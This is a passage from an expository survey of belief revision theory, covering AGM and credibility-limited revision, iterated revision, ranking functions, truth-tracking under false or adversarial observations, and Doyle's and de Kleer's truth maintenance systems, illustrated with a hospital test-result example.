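An AGM agent is never permanently certain of what it has observed, because it can remove any sentence that is not a logical truth, including "the result was positive". When the nurse corrects herself, the agent accepts "negative". If she says she misread the form and doesn't know the result, the agent can contract by "positive".

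But Success means that the agent cannot reject a new input. Suppose it has accepted "negative" on the evidence of three printed copies, and an attacker then sends "positive". The agent must accept "positive" and give up "negative", however good the earlier evidence was. The quality of that evidence can affect only which other beliefs it gives up. An honest source can reverse the damage with one more message, but the attacker can then reverse that, so the agent believes whichever message came last. A planted Jeffrey shift has a similar effect, but it comes with a number that the agent could cap.

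The agent can also lose beliefs unrelated to the input. The basic postulates permit an agent to discard everything except the input and its consequences whenever an input contradicts its beliefs. Such an agent could lose all its knowledge of medicine because of one test result. Rohit Parikh proposed also requiring the agent to divide its belief set into parts with no vocabulary in common and change only the parts that the input concerns.

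Recording reports would help here too. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that a revised belief set contains the information received but not the fact that the agent received it. A designer could instead use "the nurse said positive" as the input, but the agent would then need a defeasible rule for inferring the result from what she said, and an entrenchment for that rule.

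### Revision that can refuse an input

Several theories drop Success. In Makinson's screened revision (1997), the agent never gives up a core set of beliefs, and it accepts an input only if it is consistent with that core. This stops an attacker from overturning the core, but it also brings back permanent certainty, because the agent can't remove a false observation that has got into the core.

Credibility-limited revision instead divides inputs into credible ones, which the agent revises by as usual, and incredible ones, which it ignores. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) calls the weakened Success postulate "relative success", meaning that the agent either accepts the input or changes nothing. The agent treats a set of possible worlds as credible, including all those compatible with its current beliefs, and accepts an input that is true in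 at least one credible world. The set can differ from one belief state to another. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) shows that AGM revision is the special case in which every world is credible. In a version from *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), the agent ignores inputs that would make its beliefs inconsistent, giving up Success to keep Consistency.

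An agent that can refuse observations will sometimes refuse true ones, and a refused observation doesn't change the agent's state. If the agent finds "positive" incredible, ten independent and honest reports of it have no effect, whereas ten likelihood ratios would have accumulated. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez's improvement operators avoid this by letting an input raise the plausibility of a sentence that the agent doesn't yet believe, so that a later input can lead the agent to believe it.

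An agent can also accept an input partially. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), an agent that receives an input of middling credibility stops believing its negation but does not add the input itself. If the agent believed that a result was negative and a stranger said it was positive, the agent would suspend judgement. This seems a sensible response to one stranger, but it also lets an attacker with limited credibility make the agent give up true beliefs. With selective revision, the agent can accept part of a message. If someone says that the result was positive and that the records office is unreliable, the agent may believe the first claim and ignore the second.

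None of these theories explains how to tell which inputs are credible. Like the report agent, they need a judgement about sources, but they reduce that judgement to two or three grades.

### Revising more than once

In Huber's example of repeated revision, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and believes that forecasters never make mistakes. She then hears that the forecast is for rain on both days. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched, so she gives it up. When Tuesday turns out sunny, she must give up either her belief that she heard the forecast correctly or her belief that forecasters never make mistakes. To choose, she needs to know which is now more entrenched. AGM theory cannot determine this, because its revision starts with a belief set and an entrenchment ranking but produces only a new belief set. *Belief Revision*, a critique of the theory, makes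 the same point about rankings of worlds.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates in 1997 to constrain what happens to the ranking. For an agent that learns p and then q:

1. If q implies p, its beliefs are the same as if it had learned only q.
2. If q contradicts p, its beliefs are also the same as if it had learned only q.
3. If it would have accepted p on learning q alone, it still accepts p.
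4. If it would not have rejected p on learning q alone, it still does not reject p.

Learning p must not change the plausibility order among the worlds where p is true, or the order among the worlds where p is false. It also must not make any world where p is true less plausible relative to a world where p is false.

The second postulate suits a learner that has been misinformed. After hearing "positive" and then "negative", the agent has the same beliefs as if it had heard only "negative". But the postulate can also make the agent discard too much. *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection that if an agent accepts a conjunction of 1,000 facts and then learns that one of them is false, the postulate requires it to believe what it would have believed without ever hearing the other 999.

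The four postulates are still compatible with rules that disagree. Lexicographic revision moves every world where the new observation holds above every world where it fails, and deletes none. Natural revision moves only the most plausible of those worlds to the top. Suppose an agent initially thinks that the result was negative and that there was no referral, and then hears "positive":

| Plausibility | Before | After lexicographic revision | After natural revision |
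|---|---|---|---|
| highest | negative, not referred | positive, referred | positive, referred |
| second | positive, referred | positive, not referred | negative, not referred |
| third | negative, referred | negative, not referred | negative, referred |
| lowest | positive, not referred | negative, referred | positive, not referred |

Both versions of the agent now believe "positive" and "referred". When they learn that there was no referral, the lexicographic agent keeps "positive" and gives up the referral rule, while the natural agent keeps the rule and gives up "positive". Natural revision gives the better answer here if the nurse was wrong, but lexicographic revision does if she was right and the hospital made an exception.

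Under lexicographic revision, an explicit correction removes all influence of a false report. Learning "positive" and then "negative" leaves the same beliefs and the same order of worlds as learning "negative" alone. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) compares what different rules can and cannot do. Lexicographic revision can always reverse the order of two worlds through some sequence of inputs, but radical revision can make some worlds permanently impossible, as conditioning can. Whether an agent reaches the truth after false inputs also depends on the rule.

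### Beliefs with finite strengths

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions represent the plausibility order with numbers. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, Spohn dates them to 1983 and 1988, when he called them ordinal conditional functions. Each world has a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity, and the agent disbelieves worlds with higher ranks more firmly. At least one world has rank 0. A proposition has the rank of the most plausible world in which it is true, and the agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

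To accept E with strength n, the agent shifts the E-worlds together until the lowest is at 0, and the other worlds together until the lowest is at n:

new rank of w = rank of w − rank of E, if E is true in w;

new rank of w = rank of w − rank of not-E + n, if E is false in w.

The differences within each group stay the same, as the probability ratios do under Jeffrey's rule. Here is the agent from the last table, with ranks added:

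| Possibility | Before | After "positive" with strength 1 | After "positive" with strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative, not referred | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| positive, referred | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| negative, referred | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| positive, not referred | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the agent then learns that there was no referral, it compares the first and last rows. With strength 1, it gives up "positive". With strength 3, it keeps "positive" and gives up the rule. With strength 2, the rows would tie, and it would suspend judgement about the result. The choice therefore depends on the strength of the nurse's word, whereas lexicographic and natural revision each fix it in advance.

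The update is also reversible. With strength 1, the nurse's report shifted the positive worlds by two ranks relative to the negative ones. If she withdraws it, shifting them back two ranks restores the first column exactly. The agent can also undo the report after receiving other evidence, as long as it has stored the size of the shift. Contracting by "positive" would instead leave the agent undecided about the result, although it believed "negative" before she spoke.

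*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* notes that updates with strength 1 satisfy the AGM postulates, while updates with infinite strength correspond to ordinary conditioning. A designer can therefore avoid permanent certainty by using only finite strengths. But someone has to choose those strengths, and explaining why a nurse's report has strength 1 rather than 3 is no easier than justifying a likelihood ratio.

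### Accepting beliefs and conditioning credences

An agent that has both credences and plain beliefs needs an acceptance rule, which determines what it believes from its credences. When evidence arrives, the agent can condition its credences and apply the acceptance rule to the result, or it can revise its existing beliefs directly. The tracking problem is to find an acceptance rule and a revision rule for which both methods always give the same beliefs. An agent with such rules could work out its new beliefs without going back to its credences.

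The obvious acceptance rule, believing whatever has a credence above some threshold such as 0.95, breaks Closure. Two propositions can each have a credence of 0.96 while their conjunction has only 0.94, so the agent believes each proposition but not the conjunction. Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule avoids this problem. In the rule's simplest form, the agent finds the smallest set of possibilities in which each member is more probable than everything outside the set combined, and believes that the truth lies in that set.

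Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012) that no sensible acceptance rule makes AGM revision track conditioning. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) gives an example of how the stability rule fails. An urn contains four red balls, three green and three blue, and someone draws one at random. No colour or pair of colours passes the stability test, so the agent has no opinion about the colour. When it learns that the ball is not green, red's probability becomes 4/7 and blue's 3/7, so the agent believes that the ball is red. This breaks Inclusion, because its old beliefs and the new evidence together imply only that the ball is red or blue.

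Lin and Kelly prefer to give up Preservation. On their rule, the agent rejects a possibility if some other possibility is more than q times as probable. Conditioning doesn't change the ratios between the surviving possibilities, so the agent can revise its beliefs by applying the old comparisons to the possibilities that remain. For example, if a ball is drawn from an urn with five red balls, three green and two blue, and q is 2, the agent believes that the ball is not blue, because red is 2.5 times as probable as blue. If it then learns that the ball is not red, it loses that belief, because green is only 1.5 times as probable as blue. This violates Preservation, since the evidence was compatible with everything the agent believed.

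*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) objects that Lin and Kelly's rule does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are probable. Suppose q is 10, one possibility has a probability of 10%, and a hundred others have 0.9% each. The agent rejects all hundred and believes the first, which is probably false. The stability rule never leads the agent to believe something that is probably false. Mierzewski keeps the stability rule and works out exactly which ways of revising beliefs can arise when it is combined with conditioning. The resulting conditions can be stated without probabilities, so tracking is possible, but they are intricate, and no ordering of worlds from most to least plausible can represent them.

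Jeffrey's rule can match AGM exactly if plain beliefs have credences of 1 or infinitesimally less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2023 result by Sven Ove Hansson: for consistent inputs, the AGM revisions of such beliefs are exactly those that some assignment of credences produces under Jeffrey's rule. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) instead uses conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability 0. Its rule satisfies all the AGM axioms and agrees with Bayes' rule, except that when an observation contradicts the model, it also removes part of the model.

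Delgrande and colleagues use ordinary numbers for probabilities. Their agent keeps every world's probability above 0 and uses the stability rule to decide what it believes. To accept an input, it uses Jeffrey's rule to raise the input's credence just enough to believe it. The success postulate holds for every consistent input. Inclusion and the first conjunction postulate sometimes fail, because raising the credence that far can create further beliefs. The first two Darwiche–Pearl postulates hold only in a weaker form.

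In the running medical example, the agent starts out believing that the result was negative and the patient is healthy. When the nurse says "positive", the agent must raise its credence in a positive result above 0.744. At 0.75, it believes that the result was positive but still that the patient is healthy, since most people who test positive are. When the nurse corrects herself, a credence of 0.51 in "negative" is enough to restore the agent's original beliefs. But its credence in disease is then 0.16, compared with 0.025 if it had never heard from her. So the smallest change that corrects the belief leaves most of the false report's effect on the credences in place.

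## Which revision rules still find the truth after false observations

An agent can satisfy every AGM postulate and still never reach the truth. Another test of a revision rule is whether an agent that keeps following it will eventually believe the truth. This question comes from formal learning theory, which studies when a learner can find the right hypothesis from an endless supply of data. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) studied it for three rules in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, first with only true observations and then with some false ones. They had announced the main results in *Belief Revision as a Truth-Tracking Process* (2011).

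### What counts as finding the truth

The framework starts with a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual, and a set of observables, which are the propositions the agent might observe. Either set can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one after another. The framework assumes that no two worlds make exactly the same observables true, because the agent could not distinguish such worlds from any data. The agent begins with a prior plausibility order over the worlds, then receives an endless sequence of observations, called a data stream, one at a time. After each observation it revises the order, and its conjecture is the set of worlds now ranked most plausible.

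An error-free stream contains only true observations and eventually includes every true observable. The agent identifies the actual world in the limit if, after finitely many observations, that world is alone at the top and stays there. The agent doesn't have to know that it has reached this point. A set of worlds is learnable if some method, of any kind, identifies the actual world on every error-free stream, whichever world in the set is actual. A revision rule is universal if it can do this for every learnable set, given a suitable prior order.

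The last section introduced two of the three rules. Lexicographic revision promotes every world where the new observation is true, while minimal revision, which that section called natural revision, promotes only the most plausible of those worlds. The third rule is conditioning. Without probabilities, it permanently deletes every world where the observation is false and keeps the rest in the same order.

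### When every observation is true

Baltag and colleagues proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision are both universal on error-free streams. Lexicographic revision keeps the worlds that conditioning would delete but ranks them below the worlds that fit all the data, so the two rules produce the same conjectures.

Minimal revision is not universal. In one counterexample, there are three possible worlds: only p is true, only q is true, or both are. The agent can observe p and q but not their negations. It has to start by ranking "both" as the least plausible world, because everything it could observe in "p only" is also true in "both", so no observation would ever count against "both". With that prior, an agent that conditions moves to "both" once it has seen p and q. Under minimal revision, observing p moves "p only" to the top of the ranking, and observing q moves "q only" to the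 top. If the two observations alternate, the agent's conjecture alternates between "p only" and "q only", and "both" stays at the bottom.

The right prior can be unusual. Suppose the agent is looking for a whole number and can observe only statements of the form "the number is at most k". If it starts by ranking 5 as most plausible and the number is really 8, everything it observes will also fit 5. All three rules keep a conjecture that fits the new data, so the agent will never abandon 5. It should instead rank larger numbers as more plausible without end. It then has no conjecture before the first observation, and afterwards it always guesses the largest number still allowed. Baltag and colleagues proved that no rule that keeps a fitting conjecture is universal without priors like this, in which plausibility can increase without end.

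If the agent can also observe negations, such as "the number is more than 5", conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed with any strict ranking that puts only finitely many worlds above each world. With finitely many worlds, any prior works.

Negations help minimal revision too. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) proved that it can learn any finite set of worlds when negations are observable, as long as the agent starts out considering all the worlds equally plausible. The worlds that fit the data then stay tied as the most plausible until only one is left. Baltag and colleagues had offered a four-world example as proof that minimal revision fails even with negations, but they assumed that some world starts out less plausible than the others. Minimal revision with negations does still fail on some infinite sets.

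In practice the gap between the rules may be moderate. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, ran series of 200 simulated tests with about five worlds, about twelve observables and random priors. On error-free data, conditioning found the actual world in 94% to 98% of tests, lexicographic revision in 97% to 99%, and minimal revision in 77% to 82%. Even the universal rules sometimes failed because no method could learn some of the random sets.

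### Errors that someone later corrects

To allow for false observations, Baltag and colleagues define a fair stream, which contains every true observable and only finitely many errors, each followed later by its negation. There is no fixed limit on the number of errors or on how long a correction takes to arrive. Nothing marks an observation as an error or a correction, so the agent observes "not p" at one time and "p" at another.

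For example, let p be "the result was positive" and q be "the hospital referred the patient", and suppose both are true of a new patient. The agent starts with all four worlds tied in plausibility. The nurse first says that the result was negative, then that it was positive, and then that the hospital referred the patient. Everything the agent hears after that is true.

| Observation | Worlds left under conditioning | Lexicographic order, most plausible first |
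|---|---|---|
| none yet | both, p only, q only, neither | all four tied |
| not p | q only, neither | q only and neither tied; then both and p only tied |
| p | none | both and p only tied; then q only and neither tied |
| q | none | both; q only; p only; neither |

Conditioning deletes the actual world at the first step and has no worlds left at the second. If the agent refused any observation that would leave it with no worlds, it would ignore "p", settle on "q only" at the next step, and stay wrong forever. The lexicographic agent finds the actual world at the third observation. Its final order is the same as if it had heard only "p" and "q".

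Lexicographic revision identifies the actual world on every fair stream whenever negations are observable, and it doesn't need the endless priors. Conditioning fails after a single error, and Baccini and colleagues point out that no choice of prior can prevent this.

Minimal revision also recovers in the example above, but not always. Baccini and colleagues use the same four worlds with "p only" as the actual one. The agent observes q, then not p, then p, and from then on only "not q", so later observations correct both false ones. But when "not q" first arrives, "p only" and "neither" are tied as the most plausible worlds where q is false, so they become the most plausible overall and remain tied. The agent therefore no longer believes p, even though it was told that p is true. Baccini and colleagues also show that starting with all four worlds tied is the only prior that works for minimal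 revision on error-free data here, so choosing another prior would not fix the problem.

It might seem that the agent only needs to hear "p" again. Repetition would help in that case, but a slightly different stream defeats minimal revision even if every truth comes up endlessly. Let "both" be the actual world, and let the agent again start with all four tied:

| Observation | Order under minimal revision, most plausible first |
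|---|---|
| p | both and p only tied; then q only and neither tied |
| not q (false) | p only; both; then q only and neither tied |
| not p (false) | q only and neither tied; then p only; both |
| q | q only; neither; p only; both |
| p | p only; q only; neither; both |
| q | q only; p only; neither; both |

If "p" and "q" keep alternating, the top two worlds keep swapping places and the actual world stays at the bottom. Two false observations have put the agent in the same position as in the three-world example, and true observations can't get it out. A lexicographic agent would be right from the fifth observation on.

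Baccini and colleagues prove that exactly the same priors suit conditioning and lexicographic revision on error-free data. For each world, there must be a finite set of true observations that hold only in that world and in worlds ranked below it. When negations are observable, these priors still suit lexicographic revision on fair streams. The corresponding condition for minimal revision on finite sets is no longer sufficient once errors can occur, and Baccini and colleagues leave open which priors, if any, work on a given set in that case.

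### Why a corrected error leaves no trace

A sequence of lexicographic revisions ranks worlds first by the most recent observation, then breaks ties by the one before it, and so on back to the prior order. Suppose the agent observes "not p", then any number of other things, then "p". The last observation separates the worlds where p is true from those where it is false. The earlier "not p" could only separate those same worlds, so it never breaks a tie, and deleting it doesn't change the final order. Baltag and colleagues prove universality by deleting every corrected error in this way, which leaves an error-free stream.

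*Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) considers an agent that began with all worlds equally plausible. The oldest observation in its sequence is redundant exactly when every consistent assignment of true or false to the later observations determines whether the oldest is true. A later repetition or denial of the oldest observation therefore always makes it redundant. Observing "p" and "q" separately later also makes redundant any old observation about p and q alone, such as "exactly one of them is true". A redundant observation stays redundant whatever the agent observes next, as *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) confirms, so an agent short of memory can safely delete it.

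A correction that denies only part of an error is not enough to remove its influence. Suppose the agent hears the false statement "neither p nor q" and then the correction "p". It now ranks "both" and "p only" at the top, as it should. But it still ranks "neither" above "q only", which it would not do if it had heard only "p". If it later has to give up p, it will also believe that q is false, because of a statement that was already corrected. This influence is hidden in the same way as the one that the Recovery postulate leaves in the Cleopatra example. Fair streams avoid this problem by requiring the exact negation of each error.

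Exact denials are easy to find in a log, but other redundancies may not be. Liberatore proves that checking for them is coNP-complete even with two observations, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Groups of learners

Observations often reach several agents separately, as when a hospital has many clerks. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026 workshop paper) gives each agent its own stream and merges the agents' orders after every step. The agents start with the same prior and follow the same rule. Together they observe every truth, though no single agent has to.

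With error-free data, conditioning works as well for a group as for one agent. The group keeps only the worlds that every member still considers possible, which are the same worlds one agent would keep after receiving all the observations. But if any member receives even one false observation, the group eliminates the actual world, as a single agent would.

Lexicographic revision is harder to merge, because its agents never rule anything out. Suppose two agents start by thinking q false, and only one of them observes q. If the merged order keeps only the comparisons on which all agents agree, the group has no view about q. With three such agents and a majority vote, the two that did not observe q outvote the one that did. Gierasimczuk and Skafte therefore propose a merge that collects the comparisons each agent has reversed since the start, so that agents who observed nothing relevant do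 not cancel the informed agent's change. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this makes lexicographic revision work for groups on error-free data.

The proposed merge can fail if one agent makes a false observation and another observes the correction. Suppose q is false and both agents initially believe that it is. One agent falsely observes q and reverses its order. Later the other agent observes "not q", which it already believed, so its order doesn't change. The merged order contains the false reversal but not the correction, and the group comes to believe q. Giving the second agent priority fixes this, but giving the first agent priority does not, so whoever merges the orders has to know which agent observed the correction.

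The group could avoid the problem by sharing its observations instead of its orders. If every error has a later correction in some agent's stream, all the agents' observations, pooled in order of arrival, form a fair stream. A single lexicographic agent can learn from this stream. However, the agents have to keep and send dated observations, whereas a merge needs only their current orders and the prior.

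### Lies that nobody corrects

A fair stream is a reasonable model of an honest but careless source. An adversary has no reason to supply one, and the theorem about lexicographic revision does not cover streams that break its conditions.

Suppose p and q are both true, and the agent observes p and then q. An attacker then plants "not p", and from then on the agent observes only q. The lexicographic agent settles on "q only" and never leaves it, although it has received just one false observation. The earlier "p" doesn't count as a correction because it came before the lie, which made it redundant by the argument above. Ten earlier reports of p would not help either, since a single planted "not p" removes them all from the order as completely as an honest correction removes an error. With likelihood ratios or Spohn's finite strengths, the ten reports would have added up.

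Honest sources can guard against this by repeating every truth infinitely often. Any finite number of lies will then be corrected, and the stream is fair whether or not the attacker cooperates. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk make a similar assumption for an agent that misreads true observations. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the misreadings eventually stop and a complete, error-free stream follows.

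An agent could also be slower to change its mind. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk study stubborn agents, which revise a belief only after the contrary observation has appeared a set number of times. Such an agent can ignore a single lie, but it will also ignore a truth it hears only once. The paper shows that conditioning and lexicographic revision are no longer universal when the agent is stubborn, even on error-free data. Both become universal again if the truths are repeated endlessly. An attacker can still make the agent revise its beliefs by repeating a lie often enough.

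Formal learning theory usually assumes something weaker than fairness. According to *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025), the standard model of noise lets an adversary insert finitely many false items and doesn't require anyone to correct them. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, describe a simple method for such data, in which the learner uses only the later half of what it has received. Because the errors are finite in number, the later half eventually contains none. An agent with a diary like Skyrms's could then use conditioning if it returned to its original order each time and conditioned that on the later half of the entries. Honest sources would need to repeat each truth often enough for the later half always to contain it.

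An adversary may also never stop lying. A lexicographic agent that hears "p" and "not p" alternately forever changes its mind at every step. No other method could do better from the observations alone, because the same stream could arise whether p is true or false.

When false observations are rare enough, some agents can still find the truth, but a lexicographic agent may not. Suppose p is true and every observation is "p" except the 10th, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on, which are "not p". The share of false observations shrinks towards zero, but the lexicographic agent still believes each one until the next observation arrives, so it never settles on p. An agent that believed whatever it had heard more often would be right throughout. Lexicographic revision fails here because it depends on the order of the observations and not on how many there are of each kind.

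Mehrotra and colleagues study a related problem with endless errors, in which a learner sees strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce new strings that belong to it. If the share of false strings tends to zero, the learner can succeed for any countable collection of candidate languages, even if infinitely many true strings never appear. Their method lowers a candidate's priority each time too many of the strings seen so far fall outside it, which happens only finitely often to the right language but infinitely often to the bad ones. If the false share can stay at some fixed level, success depends on the collection. With up to a quarter of the strings false, the learner can succeed for any collection of four languages, but for every fixed share there is some finite collection for which it fails. Producing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language, which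 is mostly impossible in this setting even with perfect data, so these results do not show that an agent could identify the actual world under the same conditions.

Real agents also have to act before the limit. A doctor decides on treatment at a particular time, and an attacker who controls the timing will send "negative" just before then. The lexicographic agent will then believe "negative", no matter how many honest corrections would have come later. None of the theorems bounds how long the agent may be wrong.

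An agent that knows the source of each report doesn't have to believe the most recent one. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) labels every report with its source and the case it concerns. In its hospital example, a test that is always reliable shows that the first patient has a certain condition. Doctor A says that the second patient has it too, and doctor B says that the second patient does not. Doctor A then says that the first patient doesn't have it. This contradicts the test, so A is not an expert on the condition. An agent that trusts sources until it has a reason not to will therefore believe B about the second patient, regardless of which doctor spoke last. The example depends on having a source that is always right, because without the test, the agent could tell only that A and B are not both experts.

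## Withdrawing the conclusions that rested on an observation

By the time an agent learns that an observation was false, it has usually drawn conclusions from it. The nurse's "positive" may have led the hospital to book treatment and invite the patient's relatives for testing. An agent with a plausibility order decides which of these conclusions to keep by comparing possible worlds. It could instead store its reasons for each conclusion and drop a conclusion when its reasons fail. Philosophers study such reasons as part of defeasible reasoning, and since the 1970s computer scientists have built programs that track them.

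### Reasons that more information can cancel

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* calls this property monotony. Suppose everyone with a positive result needs treatment, and this patient had a positive result. It follows that the patient needs treatment, and no further premise can remove that conclusion. Adding "this patient does not need treatment" only makes the agent's premises contradictory.

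In defeasible reasoning, an agent may have good reason to believe a conclusion and still have to give it up after learning more. "The nurse said the result was positive" is such a reason to believe that it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock developed the theory of such reasons from an idea of Roderick Chisholm's, in work that began in 1967. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* calls a reason conclusive if it logically entails its conclusion. Other reasons are prima facie, meaning they create a presumption in favour of the conclusion. A defeater is information that cancels this presumption.

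A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. If a printout shows that the result was negative, it rebuts the nurse's report. An undercutting defeater, like the deceptive light in the cloth example, removes the reason's support for the conclusion. Learning that the nurse read from another patient's file undercuts her report but is no evidence that the result was negative, so the result is unknown.

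Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, expresses defeasible reasons as rules. One for the nurse would be:

nurse said positive : M positive / positive.

The condition comes before the colon and the conclusion after the slash. M means "it is consistent to suppose that". So if the nurse said "positive", and nothing the agent accepts rules out a positive result, the agent concludes that the result was positive.

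This rule copes with an agent that comes to accept "negative", but it fails when the nurse read the wrong file. Nothing then contradicts "positive", so the rule still applies. Whoever writes the rule has to include the possible fault:

nurse said positive : M (positive and the report is sound) / positive.

Pollock observes that all the formal theories include rebutting defeaters, but undercutting ones are easier to leave out. In a later overview, *Defeasible Reasoning*, he complains that AI researchers had produced accounts that were "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve" and could not accommodate the kinds of defeasible reasoning people use.

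### Doyle's truth maintenance system

A truth maintenance system is a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws beliefs whose reasons fail. It is part of a larger reasoning program, which draws the inferences and passes them to the system to record. Jon Doyle published an influential one in 1979, and his *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified formal account of it.

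The system stores nodes, which stand for possible beliefs, and labels each one "in" if the agent believes it and "out" if it does not. A node that is out need not be false. Both "positive" and "negative" can be out, which is how the system represents an unknown result. Each reason has an inlist, an outlist and a consequent. If everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out, the consequent must be in. A premise is a node with a reason whose two lists are empty. Here is a small network for the hospital:

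| Reason | Inlist | Outlist | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | nurse said positive |
| 2 | nurse said positive | report faulty | positive |
| 3 | positive | none | book treatment |
| 4 | positive | none | test relatives |
| 5 | none | none | symptoms |
| 6 | symptoms | none | book treatment |

At the start, every node is in except "report faulty", which has no reason. Now suppose the agent withdraws the nurse's word by deleting reason 1. The system relabels the nodes as follows:

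1. "Nurse said positive" has no other reason, so it goes out.
2. "Positive" depended on it through reason 2 and has no other reason, so it goes out.
3. "Test relatives" depended on "positive" alone, so it goes out.
4. "Book treatment" loses reason 3, but reason 6 still applies because "symptoms" is in. It stays in, and the system now records reason 6 as its support.
5. "Symptoms" and "report faulty" do not depend on the nurse's word, so their labels stay the same.

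The agent should delete reason 1 if the nurse never made the report, for example because the agent misheard. If she made it but read the wrong file, the agent should keep reason 1 and add two more: a premise "wrong file" and a reason leading from "wrong file" to "report faulty".

| Node | At the start | After deleting the nurse's word | After learning of the wrong file instead |
|---|---|---|---|
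| nurse said positive | in | out | in |
| report faulty | out | out | in |
| positive | in | out | out |
| test relatives | in | out | out |
| symptoms | in | in | in |
| book treatment | in | in | in |

This is the response that Weisberg argued Jeffrey's rule could not produce, and the one Jane needed when her laboratory assistant turned out to be a liar. It is also easy to extend to a new defeater, which needs only one more reason for "report faulty" instead of values for every combination of defeaters. The agent can add that reason when it first learns that such a fault is possible.

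The system keeps a reason even while it does not apply. If the nurse's word is restored, the system brings "positive" and "test relatives" back in without deriving them again. The Recovery postulate restored too much in the Cleopatra example, but this system would not. The novel would be the reason for "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", and each of these would be a reason for "she had a child". Withdrawing the novel puts all three out. When a reliable source later supports "she had a child", only that node comes back in.

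A credence alone could not guide these changes, because it doesn't record the reasons for a conclusion. Two agents might be equally confident that the patient needs treatment, one because of the nurse's report and the other because of the symptoms, and only the first should reconsider when the nurse proves wrong. A belief set also leaves out these reasons. A probability distribution can represent them by including propositions about the nurse's report and its possible faults, as the report agent's did, but those propositions then serve much the same purpose as the stored reasons.

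### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose the ward keeps a list of patients with positive results. The agent treats "positive" as a reason for "on the list" and "on the list" as a reason for "positive". If it then withdraws the nurse's statement, the two beliefs would still support each other. A program that only checked each reason separately could keep both indefinitely.

Doyle's system prevents this by requiring a noncircular argument for every node that is in. Without the nurse's statement, neither node has one, so both go out. But the system can only detect loops in the reasons it has stored. If a clerk wrote the list from the nurse's statement, but the agent entered "on the list" as a premise, the system treats the list as independent evidence and "positive" stays in.

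Outlists can also form loops. If the only reason to believe something requires it to be out, no labelling is acceptable. Other loops have more than one acceptable labelling, as when "positive" is in unless "negative" is, and "negative" is in unless "positive" is. Doyle's system tries to change as few labels as possible, but only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow. An agent with these two reasons would therefore keep whichever result it believed first. An attacker would want to report before the honest source, unlike in AGM revision, where the newest report takes priority.

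A designer can avoid this by putting the opposing report on each outlist instead of the opposing result. When two reports conflict, the agent then believes neither result. An attacker can still make the agent suspend a true belief with one false report.

### Deciding which report to distrust

If the hospital network is in its initial state and a printout reads "negative", the agent adds that reading as a premise, with a reason leading from it to "negative" unless "misprint" is in. Both "positive" and "negative" are then in. The system does not represent what its nodes mean, so the larger program has to mark these two as a contradiction.

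A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. In Doyle's system an assumption is a node whose current reason has something on its outlist, so "positive" and "negative" both qualify. The procedure chooses one to give up and adds a reason for a node on its outlist. If it gives up "negative", the new reason is:

printout says negative, and positive → misprint.

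"Misprint" comes in and "negative" goes out. The agent now blames the records office for the nurse's error, as the fact agent did, but it has recorded a reason for the blame, and that reason depends on "positive". When the agent learns about the wrong file, "positive" goes out, "misprint" goes out too, and "negative" comes back in.

The procedure could equally well have rejected the assumption that the nurse was right. It favours giving up assumptions that don't rest on other assumptions, but that doesn't determine which of these two to reject. More printouts wouldn't help either, because the procedure doesn't weigh evidence. If it kept rejecting the printout instead of the nurse's word, it would treat three copies as three misprints.

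To choose well, the agent needs numbers like those the report agent had, but the network contains none of them. For example, suppose a nurse is right 98% of the time, a printout is right 99% of the time, and the original credence in a positive result was 0.0725. If the nurse reports a positive result and the printout shows a negative one, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the nurse is wrong.

Because the labels have no numbers, they also don't show when a conclusion is weakly supported. "Book treatment" has the same label whether it rests on a test result and symptoms or on symptoms alone. If each step in a chain of fourteen defeasible reasons has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is 49%, but the last node is labelled "in" just like the first.

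Backtracking never removes a premise, so if the agent had entered "positive" and "negative" directly as premises, the system would keep both as beliefs despite the contradiction.

### Several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so an agent cannot easily compare what follows if the nurse is right with what follows if the printout is right. Johan de Kleer designed a system that can, which he describes in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). He objects that earlier systems overreact to contradictions. If two assumptions conflict, the agent should avoid conclusions that need both, but it can still usefully explore each one separately.

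In de Kleer's system, a set of assumptions is called an environment. Each node's label lists the smallest environments from which the node follows, leaving out any that lead to a contradiction. The system stores contradictory environments in a separate list of "nogoods".

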